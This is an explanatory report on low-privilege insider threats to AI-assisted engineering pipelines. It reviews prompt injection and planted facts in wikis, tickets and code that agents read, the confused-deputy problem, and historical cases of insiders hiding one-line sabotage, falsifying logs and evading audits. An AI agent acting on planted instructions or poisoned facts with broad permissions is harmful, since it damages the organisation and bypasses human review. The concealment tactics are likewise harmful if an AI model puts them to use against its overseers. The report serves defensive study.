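# Insider and low-privilege threats to AI-assisted engineering pipelines

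## What is a low-privilege insider threat in an AI-assisted engineering pipeline?

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will use it to harm that organisation. Researchers have studied such people for a quarter of a century, largely through court records. An engineering pipeline is the chain of steps by which a company turns a request into running software. Companies have recently added AI agents, which are language models that use tools to read, write and run things on someone's behalf, to most of those steps. These agents read what staff write, including wikis, tickets, chat, code comments, configuration files and internal databases. This raises a question that earlier researchers had little reason to ask: how much harm can someone do with no special permissions, only the right to edit something an agent will later read?

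### Who counts, and what they do

Official definitions of an insider are broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, such as a repair person with a badge. In a pipeline, the people who matter most are those who currently have authorised access to the organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and interns.

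The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a manual from Carnegie Mellon University, defines a privileged user as one whom the organisation trusts to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not. A low-privilege insider can write ordinary shared content but cannot directly perform the sensitive action at stake, such as releasing software to customers. Privilege therefore depends on the action, and a senior engineer who can release the search service but not the payments service is a low-privilege insider with respect to payments.

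Few authors have considered the low-privilege insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the insider threat to AI developers as employees or contractors with privileged access, which on a plain reading excludes interns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists an insider who hands out over-broad credentials among its adversaries, but attributes tampering with a document or ticket to an external attacker. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The new material on AI covers the use of AI to deceive employees but omits the risks from agents, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

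A low-privilege insider can make a small manipulation, which is a change that is tiny compared with the system it affects and could pass for routine work or an honest mistake. Altering one figure in a table would qualify. CISA rightly separates accidents and negligence from intentional harm, but the difference is the person's intent, which an edit log doesn't record.

Insider crime is usually divided into theft, sabotage and fraud. CISA defines theft as the taking of money or intellectual property, and sabotage as deliberate harm to physical or virtual infrastructure, with examples that include damaging equipment, deleting code and ignoring maintenance procedures. CERT, Carnegie Mellon's insider-threat programme, defines fraud more narrowly than everyday usage does, as unauthorised changes to an organisation's data (but not its programs) for personal gain, or theft of information that leads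 to identity crime (O'Reilly, *Chapter 4. Insider Fraud*). In 2009 the programme still had a single category for theft or modification for financial gain, according to the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018). A small manipulation can be used for any of the three. An altered figure may crash a service or send a payment to the wrong account, and if an AI agent reads the data, a line of text in it may get the agent to reveal a secret.

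There is some evidence that saboteurs alter data more often than they insert malicious code. In the cases that Gardner and colleagues tallied, insiders modified critical data in 135 incidents, deleted it in 91 and inserted malicious code in 42. The underlying collection includes only insiders who were caught and then convicted or found liable, so subtle modifications are probably under-represented. The tally also does not show how small the modifications were.

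### From ticket to release

Work on software usually begins with a ticket, a written request or fault report. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a ticket that Amazon's monitoring software opened at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Within thirteen and a half minutes, an agent had added a diagnosis, ruled out the rival explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it, made the decision and typed one sentence. The agent draws on years of runbooks (instructions for handling faults), alarm wikis and notes from past incidents. Somarouthu notes that 96.9% of its tool calls are reads, which are safe and reversible, and that the team can put a gate in front of the rest. This is reassuring about what the agent might break, but the agent might still be misled by text that other people wrote and it reads.

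The next stages are a design note, in which an engineer explains what to change and why, and then the code. A coding agent reads both, along with much of the material around them. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes three attack routes: an instruction file that the assistant loads automatically when a developer opens the project, the documentation, and the source code itself. Agents may also query a database of how the parts of a codebase depend on one another; the one in *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) held about 42 million entries. Agents also write code at this stage. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a typical job, in which an agent reads the layout of a database of personal data, rewrites the code that handles the data, and runs the tests.

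In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the main code. Review is the classic place for separation of duties, the rule that no one person can complete a sensitive change alone. Delaney and colleagues name code review among the workflows into which AI developers are building their internal models. An agent that comments on a change is one more reader, but if its comment counts as the required sign-off, it becomes an approver, and the author may be the only human who has looked at the change. Coding agents also run test suites and install software packages themselves, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of programming by instructing a model.

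The evidence that agents hold real power at the last step, release, is journalistic and contested. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* relays a Financial Times report on two outages at Amazon. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, as they normally would. Amazon replied that AI's involvement was a coincidence, that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same trouble, and that its agent asks for authorisation before it acts. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports on agents that work after release. They look for the root causes of failures in running systems and speed up patching, which sends new work back to the start of the pipeline.

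### An open page and a powerful reader

Suppose everyone on a company's staff, including an intern, can edit a wiki page that lists the default settings of a payments service, such as how many seconds it waits for a bank to answer before giving up. For years this was safe enough because an engineer read the page, checked for odd figures, and entered the settings by hand. The engineer's judgement was the safeguard, though nobody had listed it as one. Now an agent with release rights reads the page and applies the settings it finds there. The intern still cannot release anything, but can cut the live service's waiting time from thirty seconds to three by editing the page.

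The central problem is that an agent may act on a page with far stronger permissions than the page's last editor has. Organisations grant edit rights widely because people judge what they read. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* reports that most current agents receive access to everything a tool can do rather than the minimum the job needs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* adds that an agent may use its access tokens regardless of where the triggering instruction came from. It also notes that the tokens stay broad because tight restrictions can stop an agent from finishing work that needs different tools at different moments. The request itself may also be loose. "Triage these tickets", an example from Surapani and colleagues, states a goal but sets no limit that a machine could check.

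Something close to the wiki example has already happened by accident. Amazon attributed one of several incidents on its retail site to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) also cites a Financial Times account, part of reporting that Amazon disputes, that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. In Amazon's version, nobody attacked anything, and a human decided whether to act on the tool's advice. But the engineer had to judge that advice, and a summary of a wiki page may omit the date that would show the page is outdated.

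People also follow bad wiki pages, but a page with many human readers has many chances of being corrected, and a puzzled reader can ask the author. An agent may also balk at a three-second limit. Experiments can measure how often agents do so, and that rate determines how much the difference between human readers and agents matters in practice.

### Instructions and facts

The intern might add text to the page that the agent takes as a command, which is called a planted instruction or an indirect prompt injection. Or the intern might change only the figure. The changed figure is a planted fact, meaning a false statement that the agent takes as true and reasons from correctly.

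Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They object that some earlier definitions, which counted any command found in data, also cover harmless text. The same instruction to delete a file can be routine maintenance when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a stranger, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot tell the two apart.

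This test is harder to apply to internal content. The framework sorts sources into authenticated ones, such as logged-in users, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages. The intern is logged in and allowed to write on the wiki, but has no authority to direct a release. The framework can record this distinction in a map of which sources may influence which, but someone has to draw the map, and few organisations have considered that a wiki page can influence production. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared professional workspaces, describes the resulting failure as treating internal workspace content as authority.

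A planted fact falls outside the definition. The agent applied the defaults on the page, following only the release engineer's instruction. A search for hidden commands will find nothing because there are none. To catch the error, someone must know the right value from another source, or at least have the page's provenance, the record of who changed it and when.

### Hardy's compiler

The underlying pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination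 for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, and the output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot check for the system directory by name, because the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code and some people may legitimately write there. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry for every new sensitive file. Hardy says the code was correct until someone added the licence. After that, the compiler "serves two masters", the user who runs it and the installation that licensed it, and cannot specify which authority applies to each write. A program is a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone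 who lacks that authority.

Tymshare first tried to fix the problem with a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

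The intern's case is nearly the same as the compiler's, with the agent in place of the compiler, its release rights in place of the licence, and the wiki page in place of the file name. Surapani and colleagues think agents recreate the problem at scale, but they note three differences. A language model's choices are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the authority passes along a chain of people and programs, and the harmful request arrives inside a document. In their worked case, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make, say, a payment. The agent hands the job to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the restriction to reading, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

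The intern's case is also harder than Hardy's because the intern doesn't run the agent, whereas Hardy's user ran the compiler. A release engineer starts the agent and is a proper principal for the action, meaning someone whose permissions and wishes count when the system authorises it. A rule that the agent may use only its invoker's authority would therefore allow the change. A capability limited to the payments service would keep the damage from spreading to other services, but would not correct a wrong number within the payments service.

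### Who made the edit?

The page history shows the intern's account, but not who was using it. The intern may have acted out of a grudge, for gain, or on behalf of someone else. The CERT National Insider Threat Center notes that outsiders had recruited many of the insiders who stole or modified information in its cases. In any of these cases, the intern would be a malicious employee who knows which pages people rely on and which figures nobody will question.

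An outsider using the intern's account has the same rights but less of that knowledge. The difference between the two can be small. *Oracle Poisoning* counts any authenticated user who can write to the database as an insider. In the system it examined, any logged-in session could do so, because the tools shared one connection that did not check individual permissions. In cloud deployments, a program on an employee's machine may pick up valid credentials from a cache, so an outsider who gets a program running there may not need a password.

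The outside contributor has no access to an employee's account, only the minimal rights that an organisation gives strangers, such as filing a support ticket or proposing a change to an open-source project. They could not edit the intern's wiki page, but if an agent reads support tickets, filing one may be enough to influence it.

Experiments on agents seldom need to tell these people apart, but defenders do. The adversary in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* can write or rename files in a project but can't touch the agent's own configuration or the network, so the results hold regardless of who changes the files. Defenses, however, affect each person differently. Stronger login checks hinder an outsider with a borrowed account but not an intern, while vetting at hiring applies to the intern but not to a stranger with a ticket. Closing the wiki to strangers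 doesn't inconvenience staff, but closing it to interns removes much of the reason for having one.

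## What small changes have insiders made, and how were they found?

Insiders were making changes as small as the intern's long before AI agents existed to act on them. The most useful examples are in a short paper from CERT, which has collected insider cases since 2001. In *Spotlight On*, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008) reviewed more than 200 cases and found 15 people who had used programming techniques to do harm. Only two of them worked as programmers. Five were system administrators, two were technical managers, two were consultants, two were students, one was a computer technician and one was a salesman. The category is loose, since the salesman's part was to install a keystroke-logging virus that an outsider had emailed to him.

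### One line, or two

The smallest changes in the study are a single line long. In a state agency's system, one line of source code sent a notice to the security office whenever anyone used a certain function. An IT manager commented the line out, so that the computer would skip it, then compiled and released the program. After that he could change information in the system undetected, and he kept up a fraud for more than two years.

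He had disabled only the alarm, so the program kept working. The only sign the security office could have seen was that no notices were arriving, which would also have been true if nobody had used the function. To tell the difference, someone there would have needed to know roughly how many notices to expect.

Another IT manager looked after a program that copied password changes between an organisation's production and development systems. He removed one line, and the program began saving the account name, old password and new password from each change as readable text in a file. This gave him access to all of those accounts. No one else on staff knew the program existed, so no colleague could ask why it had changed.

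A programmer added two lines of code to his employer's main product, an interface that carried messages between networks. Once triggered, the lines inserted the letter "i" at random into customers' transmissions. He checked them in from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so the company's record attributed the change to the wrong person. He later left the company voluntarily, and five months after that the code ran and disrupted service to customers.

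Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, describe what is evidently the same case but put the delay at more than six months. They also use it to show the danger of having no configuration management, the practice of tracking every version of a system's software. In the later account, the programmer used a version-control platform, so some tracking existed. The disagreement is minor, but it is a reason to treat the durations in these files as approximate.

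This programmer was closer to a low-privilege insider than either of the two IT managers, who had much more power over the systems they altered. Checking in code is ordinary work for a programmer and doesn't require the right to release the product.

Some of the harm in the study was obvious. A system administrator who thought his bonus was too small deleted 10 billion files and took down nearly 2,000 servers at the main office and 370 at branches. But he spread his code through the company's standard method of distributing software.

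Another administrator, fearing layoffs, hid code in existing scripts on his company's servers. The code was set to wipe critical data from more than 70 servers on his next birthday, about six months away. He kept his job but left the code in place, and a programming error stopped it from running on his birthday. He allegedly fixed the error six months later and set the code to run on his following birthday, but a colleague investigating a system error found it a few months before that date.

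A small change can also be meant to mislead investigators. Keeney and colleagues describe an insider who repaired a network disruption and framed his supervisor for it. He planted a logic bomb, which is harmful code triggered by a date or an event, on the company's system. He then added a false entry to the network log recording that the supervisor had downloaded it. The bomb never went off, but he used it and the log entry as evidence that the supervisor had crashed the network.

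### Why the controls failed

In the 15 cases that Cappelli and colleagues tabulated, 13 insiders altered system executables, the files that a computer runs as programs. The researchers had chosen the cases for their use of programming, which helps explain that high figure. Five insiders altered critical data, eight denied people a critical service and one exported critical data. Nine showed disgruntlement, nine had behaved in ways that caused concern, and eight had some issue over promotion, pay or employment status. Ten wanted revenge, and four wanted money.

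Cappelli and colleagues' most important conclusion is that, in all 15 cases, change controls might have exposed the malicious change before it went live. Change controls are the rules and tools an organisation uses to record each alteration to its software and decide whether to release it. Some of the organisations already had tools that tracked and logged changes, but the controls failed because the tool let someone release software without approval from a trusted second person, or because nobody audited the log for unauthorised changes.

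Recording a change does not prevent it. System logs helped identify the culprit in 70% of the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, and auditing procedures helped in 13%. Organisations mostly checked their logs after they noticed damage.

Keeney and colleagues describe a fuller procedure. The organisation securely stores a trusted record of each machine's configuration, compares the live machine with it at intervals, and has a person examine any difference. The organisation updates the record with each legitimate release, and more than one person must authorise the update. If one person could authorise it alone, an insider could make a harmful change and then add it to the trusted record. They warn that the procedure isn't foolproof and depends on strict monitoring and follow-through.

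In the state agency, a comparison of this kind would have shown one altered line, but a reviewer would still have had to understand what the line did and wonder why anyone wanted it gone. Cappelli and colleagues also recommend that independent testers test each change before release, but testing seems less likely than comparison to catch changes this small. A test would have revealed the silenced notice only if someone had thought to check that the notice went out, and the programmer's two lines did nothing visible until months after he had left. Neither method helps with software that the reviewers have never heard of, such as the password program.

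The finding about change controls also rests on hindsight. The study includes only cases in which an insider succeeded or came close, so it covers no organisations whose controls worked, and nobody measured how often a second reader would have approved the bad line. The study supports the modest conclusion that these changes left traces a person could have read, and that no one in these organisations had the job of reading them before release.

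### The sabotage cases and the MERIT model

The 2005 study covers 49 incidents of sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. The researchers found the incidents in news and court databases and in Secret Service files. For each one, they worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, and answered several hundred questions about the person and the technology. They also interviewed one of the insiders, as well as people at 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecutors' offices.

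The typical saboteur in these files had once held high privileges and had since lost them. When hired, 57% of the insiders received administrator access and another 33% received other privileged access, but only 43% had authorised access at the time of the attack. Former staff made up 59% of the group. In 61% of cases, the insiders used fairly simple methods, such as ordinary user commands.

People usually discovered the incidents by noticing the damage. An irregularity in information or in a system revealed 63% of the incidents, and a system failure revealed 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security staff, including customers and supervisors, detected 71%. That last figure may reflect the size of the employers more than the nature of the attacks, because 19 of the 46 organisations whose size is known had no more than 100 employees, and a firm that small may have no security staff.

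The cause of the damage is not always found right away. After a reprimand, one network administrator got into restricted workstations and planted code that wiped three servers several days later. An outside consultant spent five days recovering them. Two days later, the servers went down again in the same way, and on this second visit the consultants finally found a script set to run at 3 a.m. every Wednesday.

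*The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) uses the sabotage cases to build a model, called MERIT, of how such an attack develops. An employee comes to expect a certain freedom, reward or standing, and the expectation grows each time the organisation meets it. Then the expectation goes unmet, for example because of a new supervisor or a missed promotion. The employee becomes disgruntled and behaves badly. Management responds with sanctions, which calm some people and further anger others. The employee then prepares the attack by, for example, creating a secret account or neglecting to make backups.

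The model includes a loop that the researchers call the trust trap. Managers who trust their staff monitor them less. They then discover fewer warning signs, so the risk seems lower and their trust grows. The loop fits the small changes well, though the model was not built for them. The manager who silenced the security notice lowered his agency's perceived risk while raising its actual risk.

In the data behind MERIT, all the insiders had unmet expectations, 97% had behaved in worrying ways that supervisors or colleagues noticed, and 87% had taken technical steps beforehand that the organisation failed to detect. Insufficient access controls helped 93% of the insiders, and one weakness was that code could be released into production without anyone verifying it.

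These figures call for caution because the model draws on only 30 of the 49 cases, chosen because their files had enough information. A file is likely to contain more information when many people noticed the insider's behaviour and told investigators about it. The categories are also broad. An insufficient salary or bonus counts as an unmet expectation, which would apply to much of any workforce. Moore and his co-authors warn that no one can generalise the findings to other cases with any confidence. In a footnote to a companion paper, *An Experience Using System Dynamics to Facilitate an Insider Threat Workshop*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues add that the case data do not support the effectiveness of the countermeasures they propose, because they could rarely obtain data on effectiveness.

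### Testing countermeasures on old cases

In 2013 Flynn, Clark and colleagues, another CERT team, tried to fill this gap by checking four countermeasures against 46 sabotage cases from CERT's database (*Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*).

One countermeasure was to restrict or monitor remote work outside a person's normal hours. In 9 of the 17 cases with relevant information, the attacker had been working remotely outside those hours. Another was to monitor people more closely around the end of their employment. Five attacks began before the day of termination, 8 on that day and 15 after it. The team also proposed blocking remote logins from machines that don't belong to the account's owner, which applied to 2 of 4 relevant cases. Its other proposal was to close every route into the system when someone leaves. In 17 of 27 cases, the insider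 had got in after leaving.

These counts show how often past attacks had a feature that the countermeasure addresses, but not whether it would have worked. Flynn and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried any of the four, and they call their results supportive but inconclusive. The coders who read the case files had not passed a test of agreement with one another, and the team did not have the same measurements for employees who did nothing wrong to use as a baseline.

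Their example of why a baseline matters is arrest records. Earlier CERT work had found that 30% of saboteurs had been arrested before, but about 30% of all American adults have been arrested by the age of 23. The comparison is rough, since 96% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study were men and their average age was 32, but it is enough to show that the 30% figure alone doesn't make a past arrest a warning sign. The same doubt applies to disgruntlement and late-night logins, and the case files alone can't be used to calculate how many innocent people such signs would flag.

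The four countermeasures are also poorly suited to catching small manipulations. Three of them mainly concern who is logged in, from where and when. The fourth, extra monitoring around a departure, does cover what the person does, but in the team's worked example only deleting a large quantity of code triggers the alert. An employee in good standing who edits a file in the office during normal working hours would pass all four.

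### Do the patterns hold in later cases?

CERT repeated its study of programming techniques five years later, when the database had grown to more than 700 cases. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) found 49 that met the study's criteria. The match with the 49 sabotage cases is a coincidence. The share was about 7%, almost the same as in the earlier study.

The later cases strengthen the earlier pattern on access. Thirty-four of the 49 insiders were current employees or contractors. Insiders most often used access that the organisation had granted them, and those who used a system account most often used their own. In the 30 cases where the time is known, 18 insiders attacked only during working hours. The 2005 saboteurs, by contrast, were usually former employees and often used someone else's account. The difference probably reflects the type of case more than the passage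 of time, since Collins and colleagues included a good deal of fraud, while Keeney and colleagues left out crimes committed mainly for money.

The insiders in the later study also altered data or programs more often than they shut systems down. Thirty-six cases involved a loss of integrity, meaning that data or programs were no longer what they should have been. Twenty involved a loss of availability and 12 a loss of confidentiality, and some cases involved more than one of these. Of the 33 organisations whose financial losses were known, 19 lost less than $100,000 and four lost $1 million or more.

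Other employees detected and reported the insider most often, and system failure accounted for 20% of detections. Logs again served mainly to establish the extent of the attack. In one case, three employees who ran an insurance-data company's systems deleted information and locked people out of machines for more than eight months, and programmed the computers to erase the evidence. The company discovered the sabotage when the three demanded more than $150,000 each to settle a discrimination claim. All three were arrested, and two were convicted.

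Later studies give less support to the picture of the insider as an angry employee. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), a set of slides from CERT's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, covers roughly 1,100 insiders who committed sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property or misuse. Of these, 51 (4.6%) showed signs of disgruntlement, compared with nine of the 15 in 2008. Thirty-four of the 51 had committed sabotage. TechTarget's *IT sabotage* summarises a 2012 study of the financial sector in which managers had identified 17% of the perpetrators as disgruntled.

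Anger therefore seems to be linked to sabotage and is little help in understanding other insider crime. The slides do not give the total number of saboteurs, so the strength of that link is unclear. The count of angry insiders may also be low because the case files lack detail, since prosecutors in a fraud case have little need to establish how the accused felt about his boss. Outsiders appear in more of these cases than anger does. They recruited or induced 14% of the insiders, and 21.3% of insiders worked with at least one outsider.

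### The attacks nobody noticed

*Insider Threats* (Schneier, 2005) points out a weakness in the sabotage study that all of this evidence shares. The researchers could examine only attacks that someone had noticed, and people notice a network failure far more readily than a theft. Schneier, a security writer, was more worried about the less obvious attacks. He also complained that the study did not acknowledge the problem. A reader corrected him in the comments by quoting the study's statement that its sources limit how far anyone can generalise, though this acknowledgement does not remove the bias.

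Suppose that 100 insiders crash a system and 300 quietly alter a record, and that organisations notice nine in ten of the crashes but only one in ten of the alterations. Their files will hold 90 crashes and 30 alterations. A researcher who counts them will conclude that three in four of these insiders cause crashes, when the true share is one in four. CERT's collection has grown to over 3,000 incidents, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, but collecting more cases in the same way does not by itself correct this error and can make researchers more confident in the wrong figure.

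Even when an insider is noticed, the case may not enter the research data. Organisations may not report insiders to the police because the damage is too slight to justify a prosecution, the evidence is lacking, or they fear bad publicity, according to Keeney and colleagues. According to The CERT Guide to Insider Threat's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, a US court found the insider guilty in each of the 700 or more incidents that the database then held. (This can't describe all the early material, since the 2005 study includes a city employee who deleted files and was never charged.) In *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009) analysed 190 of the approximately 250 cases they had collected, leaving out those that were still before the courts or had too little information.

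A small manipulation is likely to fail each of these tests. It may do little visible damage, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a one-character error was deliberate. The files therefore under-represent small changes and probably overstate how much damage a typical insider attack does. They may also understate how long small changes last. The fraud at the state agency ran for more than two years, and a similar fraud that is still running would not appear in any database.

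The effect on motive is just as strong. People who want revenge often want the victim to suffer visibly, so they tend to cause incidents that people notice. Someone who wants money or works for a foreign government has good reason to keep the system running. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the 2005 cases, but the researchers had selected incidents in which the main aim was to do harm, so the figure was almost bound to be high. Consistent with this, the longest concealment reported among the 15 programming cases was in a fraud.

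Estimates of skill are harder to correct, because the bias may run in both directions. Careless people are easier to catch, so more careful insiders may be missing from the files, which would make the average insider there less skilled than the real one. In the 2005 study, a third of the saboteurs gave themselves away in part through their own internet address, and 24% through a username. On the other hand, a study of computer sabotage will include administrators who can write a logic bomb and miss the clerk who changes a figure in a spreadsheet. In the 2005 study, 86% of the insiders held technical jobs. This doesn't show that non-technical staff rarely do harm through small changes, because theirs are the changes such a study is least likely to include.

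The bias matters much less for claims about what is possible. One case is enough to show that a single altered line can hide a fraud for two years, or that a version record can name the wrong person. But the files are poor evidence of how often such things happen, and Cappelli and colleagues do not report how anyone found the two one-line changes.

The table lists the best-documented changes and two cruder attacks for comparison. The first four cases come from Cappelli and colleagues, the next two from Keeney and colleagues, and the last from Collins and colleagues.

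| Manipulation | Access needed | Time hidden | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line commented out, which silenced a notice to the security office | Ability to edit, compile and release the agency's code | More than two years | Not reported |
| One line removed, so that a program saved passwords as readable text | Control of a program that no one else on staff knew about | Not reported | Not reported |
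| Two lines added to a communications product | Ability to check in code, plus the boss's computer and username | Until five months after the programmer left (more than six in the 2005 account) | The code ran and disrupted customers' service |
| Destructive code in server scripts, timed for a birthday | System administrator's access | About a year or more | A colleague was investigating a system error |
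| False log entry that blamed a supervisor | Ability to alter the network log | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scheduled script that wiped three servers | Administrator login at a restricted workstation | More than a week, including one full recovery | Outside consultants found it after the second failure |
| Repeated deletions and lock-outs at an insurance-data company | Responsibility for running the company's systems | More than eight months | The insiders demanded money |

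## How do insiders working for someone else avoid notice?

An insider who works for someone else usually needs to keep their job. A foreign intelligence service wants its source in place for years, so the source has to behave as colleagues expect. The fullest public accounts of such insiders come from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, who have reconstructed two long espionage careers.

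### Hanssen's searches

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and sold secrets to Soviet and then Russian intelligence in three periods between 1979 and 2001. Those secrets contributed to the execution of at least three American sources. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, draws on more than 368,000 pages of documents, over 200 interviews, and lengthy questioning of Hanssen himself.

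From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at the State Department, where he had a few hours of work a day and no supervision. The FBI gave him a computer connected to its Automated Case Support system, which held its case files. He often searched the system for his own name and address, and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to find out whether anyone suspected him. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's hunt for a Russian spy in American intelligence. Hanssen was that spy, but the investigators were pursuing a CIA officer, whose name he found within a day.

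A commission that studied FBI security after Hanssen's arrest found that he had read thousands of files with his ordinary access rights, according to Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002). The system could restrict access to sensitive files, and the restrictions worked when staff used them properly. But the system was so hard to use, and the staff so poorly trained, that they also routinely posted the same information to unrestricted administrative files.

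The system also logged searches, but the FBI reviewed the log only when someone had alleged wrongdoing, even though the searches were the best available grounds for an allegation.

When people noticed something odd, Hanssen had an excuse. In the early 1990s he broke into the hard drives of colleagues and superiors, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself as a demonstration of poor security. Later, when technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Both stories are believable from an agent known for his interest in computers. But the FBI recorded neither incident in his personnel or security file, so whoever heard the second excuse could not look up the first.

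The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was not a master spy. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and deposited its cash in an account in his own name a block from FBI headquarters. Much of his conduct was far outside his job, and he escaped notice because hardly anyone was looking. His case is therefore good evidence about neglected controls, but we can infer little from it about how a careful insider would fare in an organisation that reads its logs.

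### Montes stays within her job

Ana Montes was a careful insider. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice. From 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001, she worked as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the American military. She spied mainly because she opposed American policy in Latin America.

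The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analyst who spied for Cuba, avoided notice. She decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building, and the guards' random bag searches reinforced that decision. She memorised what she read and passed it on in conversation or in notes written from memory. She also assumed that the DIA could trace its employees' computer use, so she searched only for topics she could explain as part of her work. She told the Cubans that she would not try to see anything outside her own area.

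Hanssen's searches for his own address would have looked suspicious to any auditor who found them, but Montes was a Cuba analyst, so her reading about Cuba would have looked like ordinary work even to an auditor who read every line of her record.

In March 1992 Montes requested her DIA security file under the Privacy Act, which lets Americans see government records about themselves. The agency reviewed the file and released the investigative material, and she photographed the reports for the Cubans. She also passed a polygraph test. In 1996 a DIA employee voiced concern about her, but a security review found insufficient reason to go further. A counterintelligence official later told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

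An analyst can also do harm through what she writes, because other people rely on it. The DoD Office of Inspector General shows that Montes was well placed to do so. She wrote reports and gave briefings on the region's armed forces, represented the DIA in meetings between agencies, and served as an expert in the military's joint intelligence centre after Cuba shot down aircraft of the exile group Brothers to the Rescue in 1996. Her supervisor said policymakers praised the clarity of her early papers. She won promotions and awards, including one from the Director of Central Intelligence.

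Published claims that she slanted her work in Cuba's favour rest largely on inference. The Washington Times (2003) called the case one of the most damaging partly because she "was able to influence U.S. policy", which describes only an opportunity to slant her work. The Center for a Free Cuba, an advocacy group, points to a 1997 Pentagon report she drafted, which found that Cuba had a "limited capacity" to harm the United States. Fidel Castro praised the report as objective, but its conclusion could have suited him even if it was correct.

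Montes told her debriefers that she had tried hard not to say or write anything she couldn't support with the available intelligence. This is plausible, since an unsupported claim might have drawn attention to her, but her word doesn't prove it. In the same debriefings she insisted that the Cubans had no part in her move to the DIA, but her lawyer had said during plea negotiations that they had targeted her to apply there.

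Even if she kept to her rule, she could have chosen which supportable statements to put first and which to leave out. To detect this, a reviewer would have to compare years of her papers with everything she had read, then decide whether an honest analyst with the same opinions might have written the same thing. One of her supervisors knew that her politics leaned left and never questioned her loyalty, which was a reasonable view of a left-leaning analyst. An engineering company would face the same difficulty in auditing a trusted expert's design notes.

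### Sabotage as ordinary incompetence

In January 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, issued its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*. The manual explained how to encourage ordinary people in enemy-held countries to obstruct the occupiers from within their own jobs. This "simple sabotage" needed no special equipment or contact with an organised group, and carried little danger of detection. Parts of the manual cover damage to machines and transport, but its best-known part recommends only doing the job badly. Managers could hold conferences when something urgent needed doing, committee members could reopen settled questions, and office workers could misfile documents or get quantities wrong when copying orders. A wrong quantity in an order is a planted fact of the kind an AI agent could now act on.

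The manual's central idea is that every kind of work has a normal level of error, and that a saboteur can do harm by raising it slightly. It recommends acts that many people could have committed. For acts that might be traced to one person, it advises doing them rarely and having a plausible excuse, as Hanssen did with his printer.

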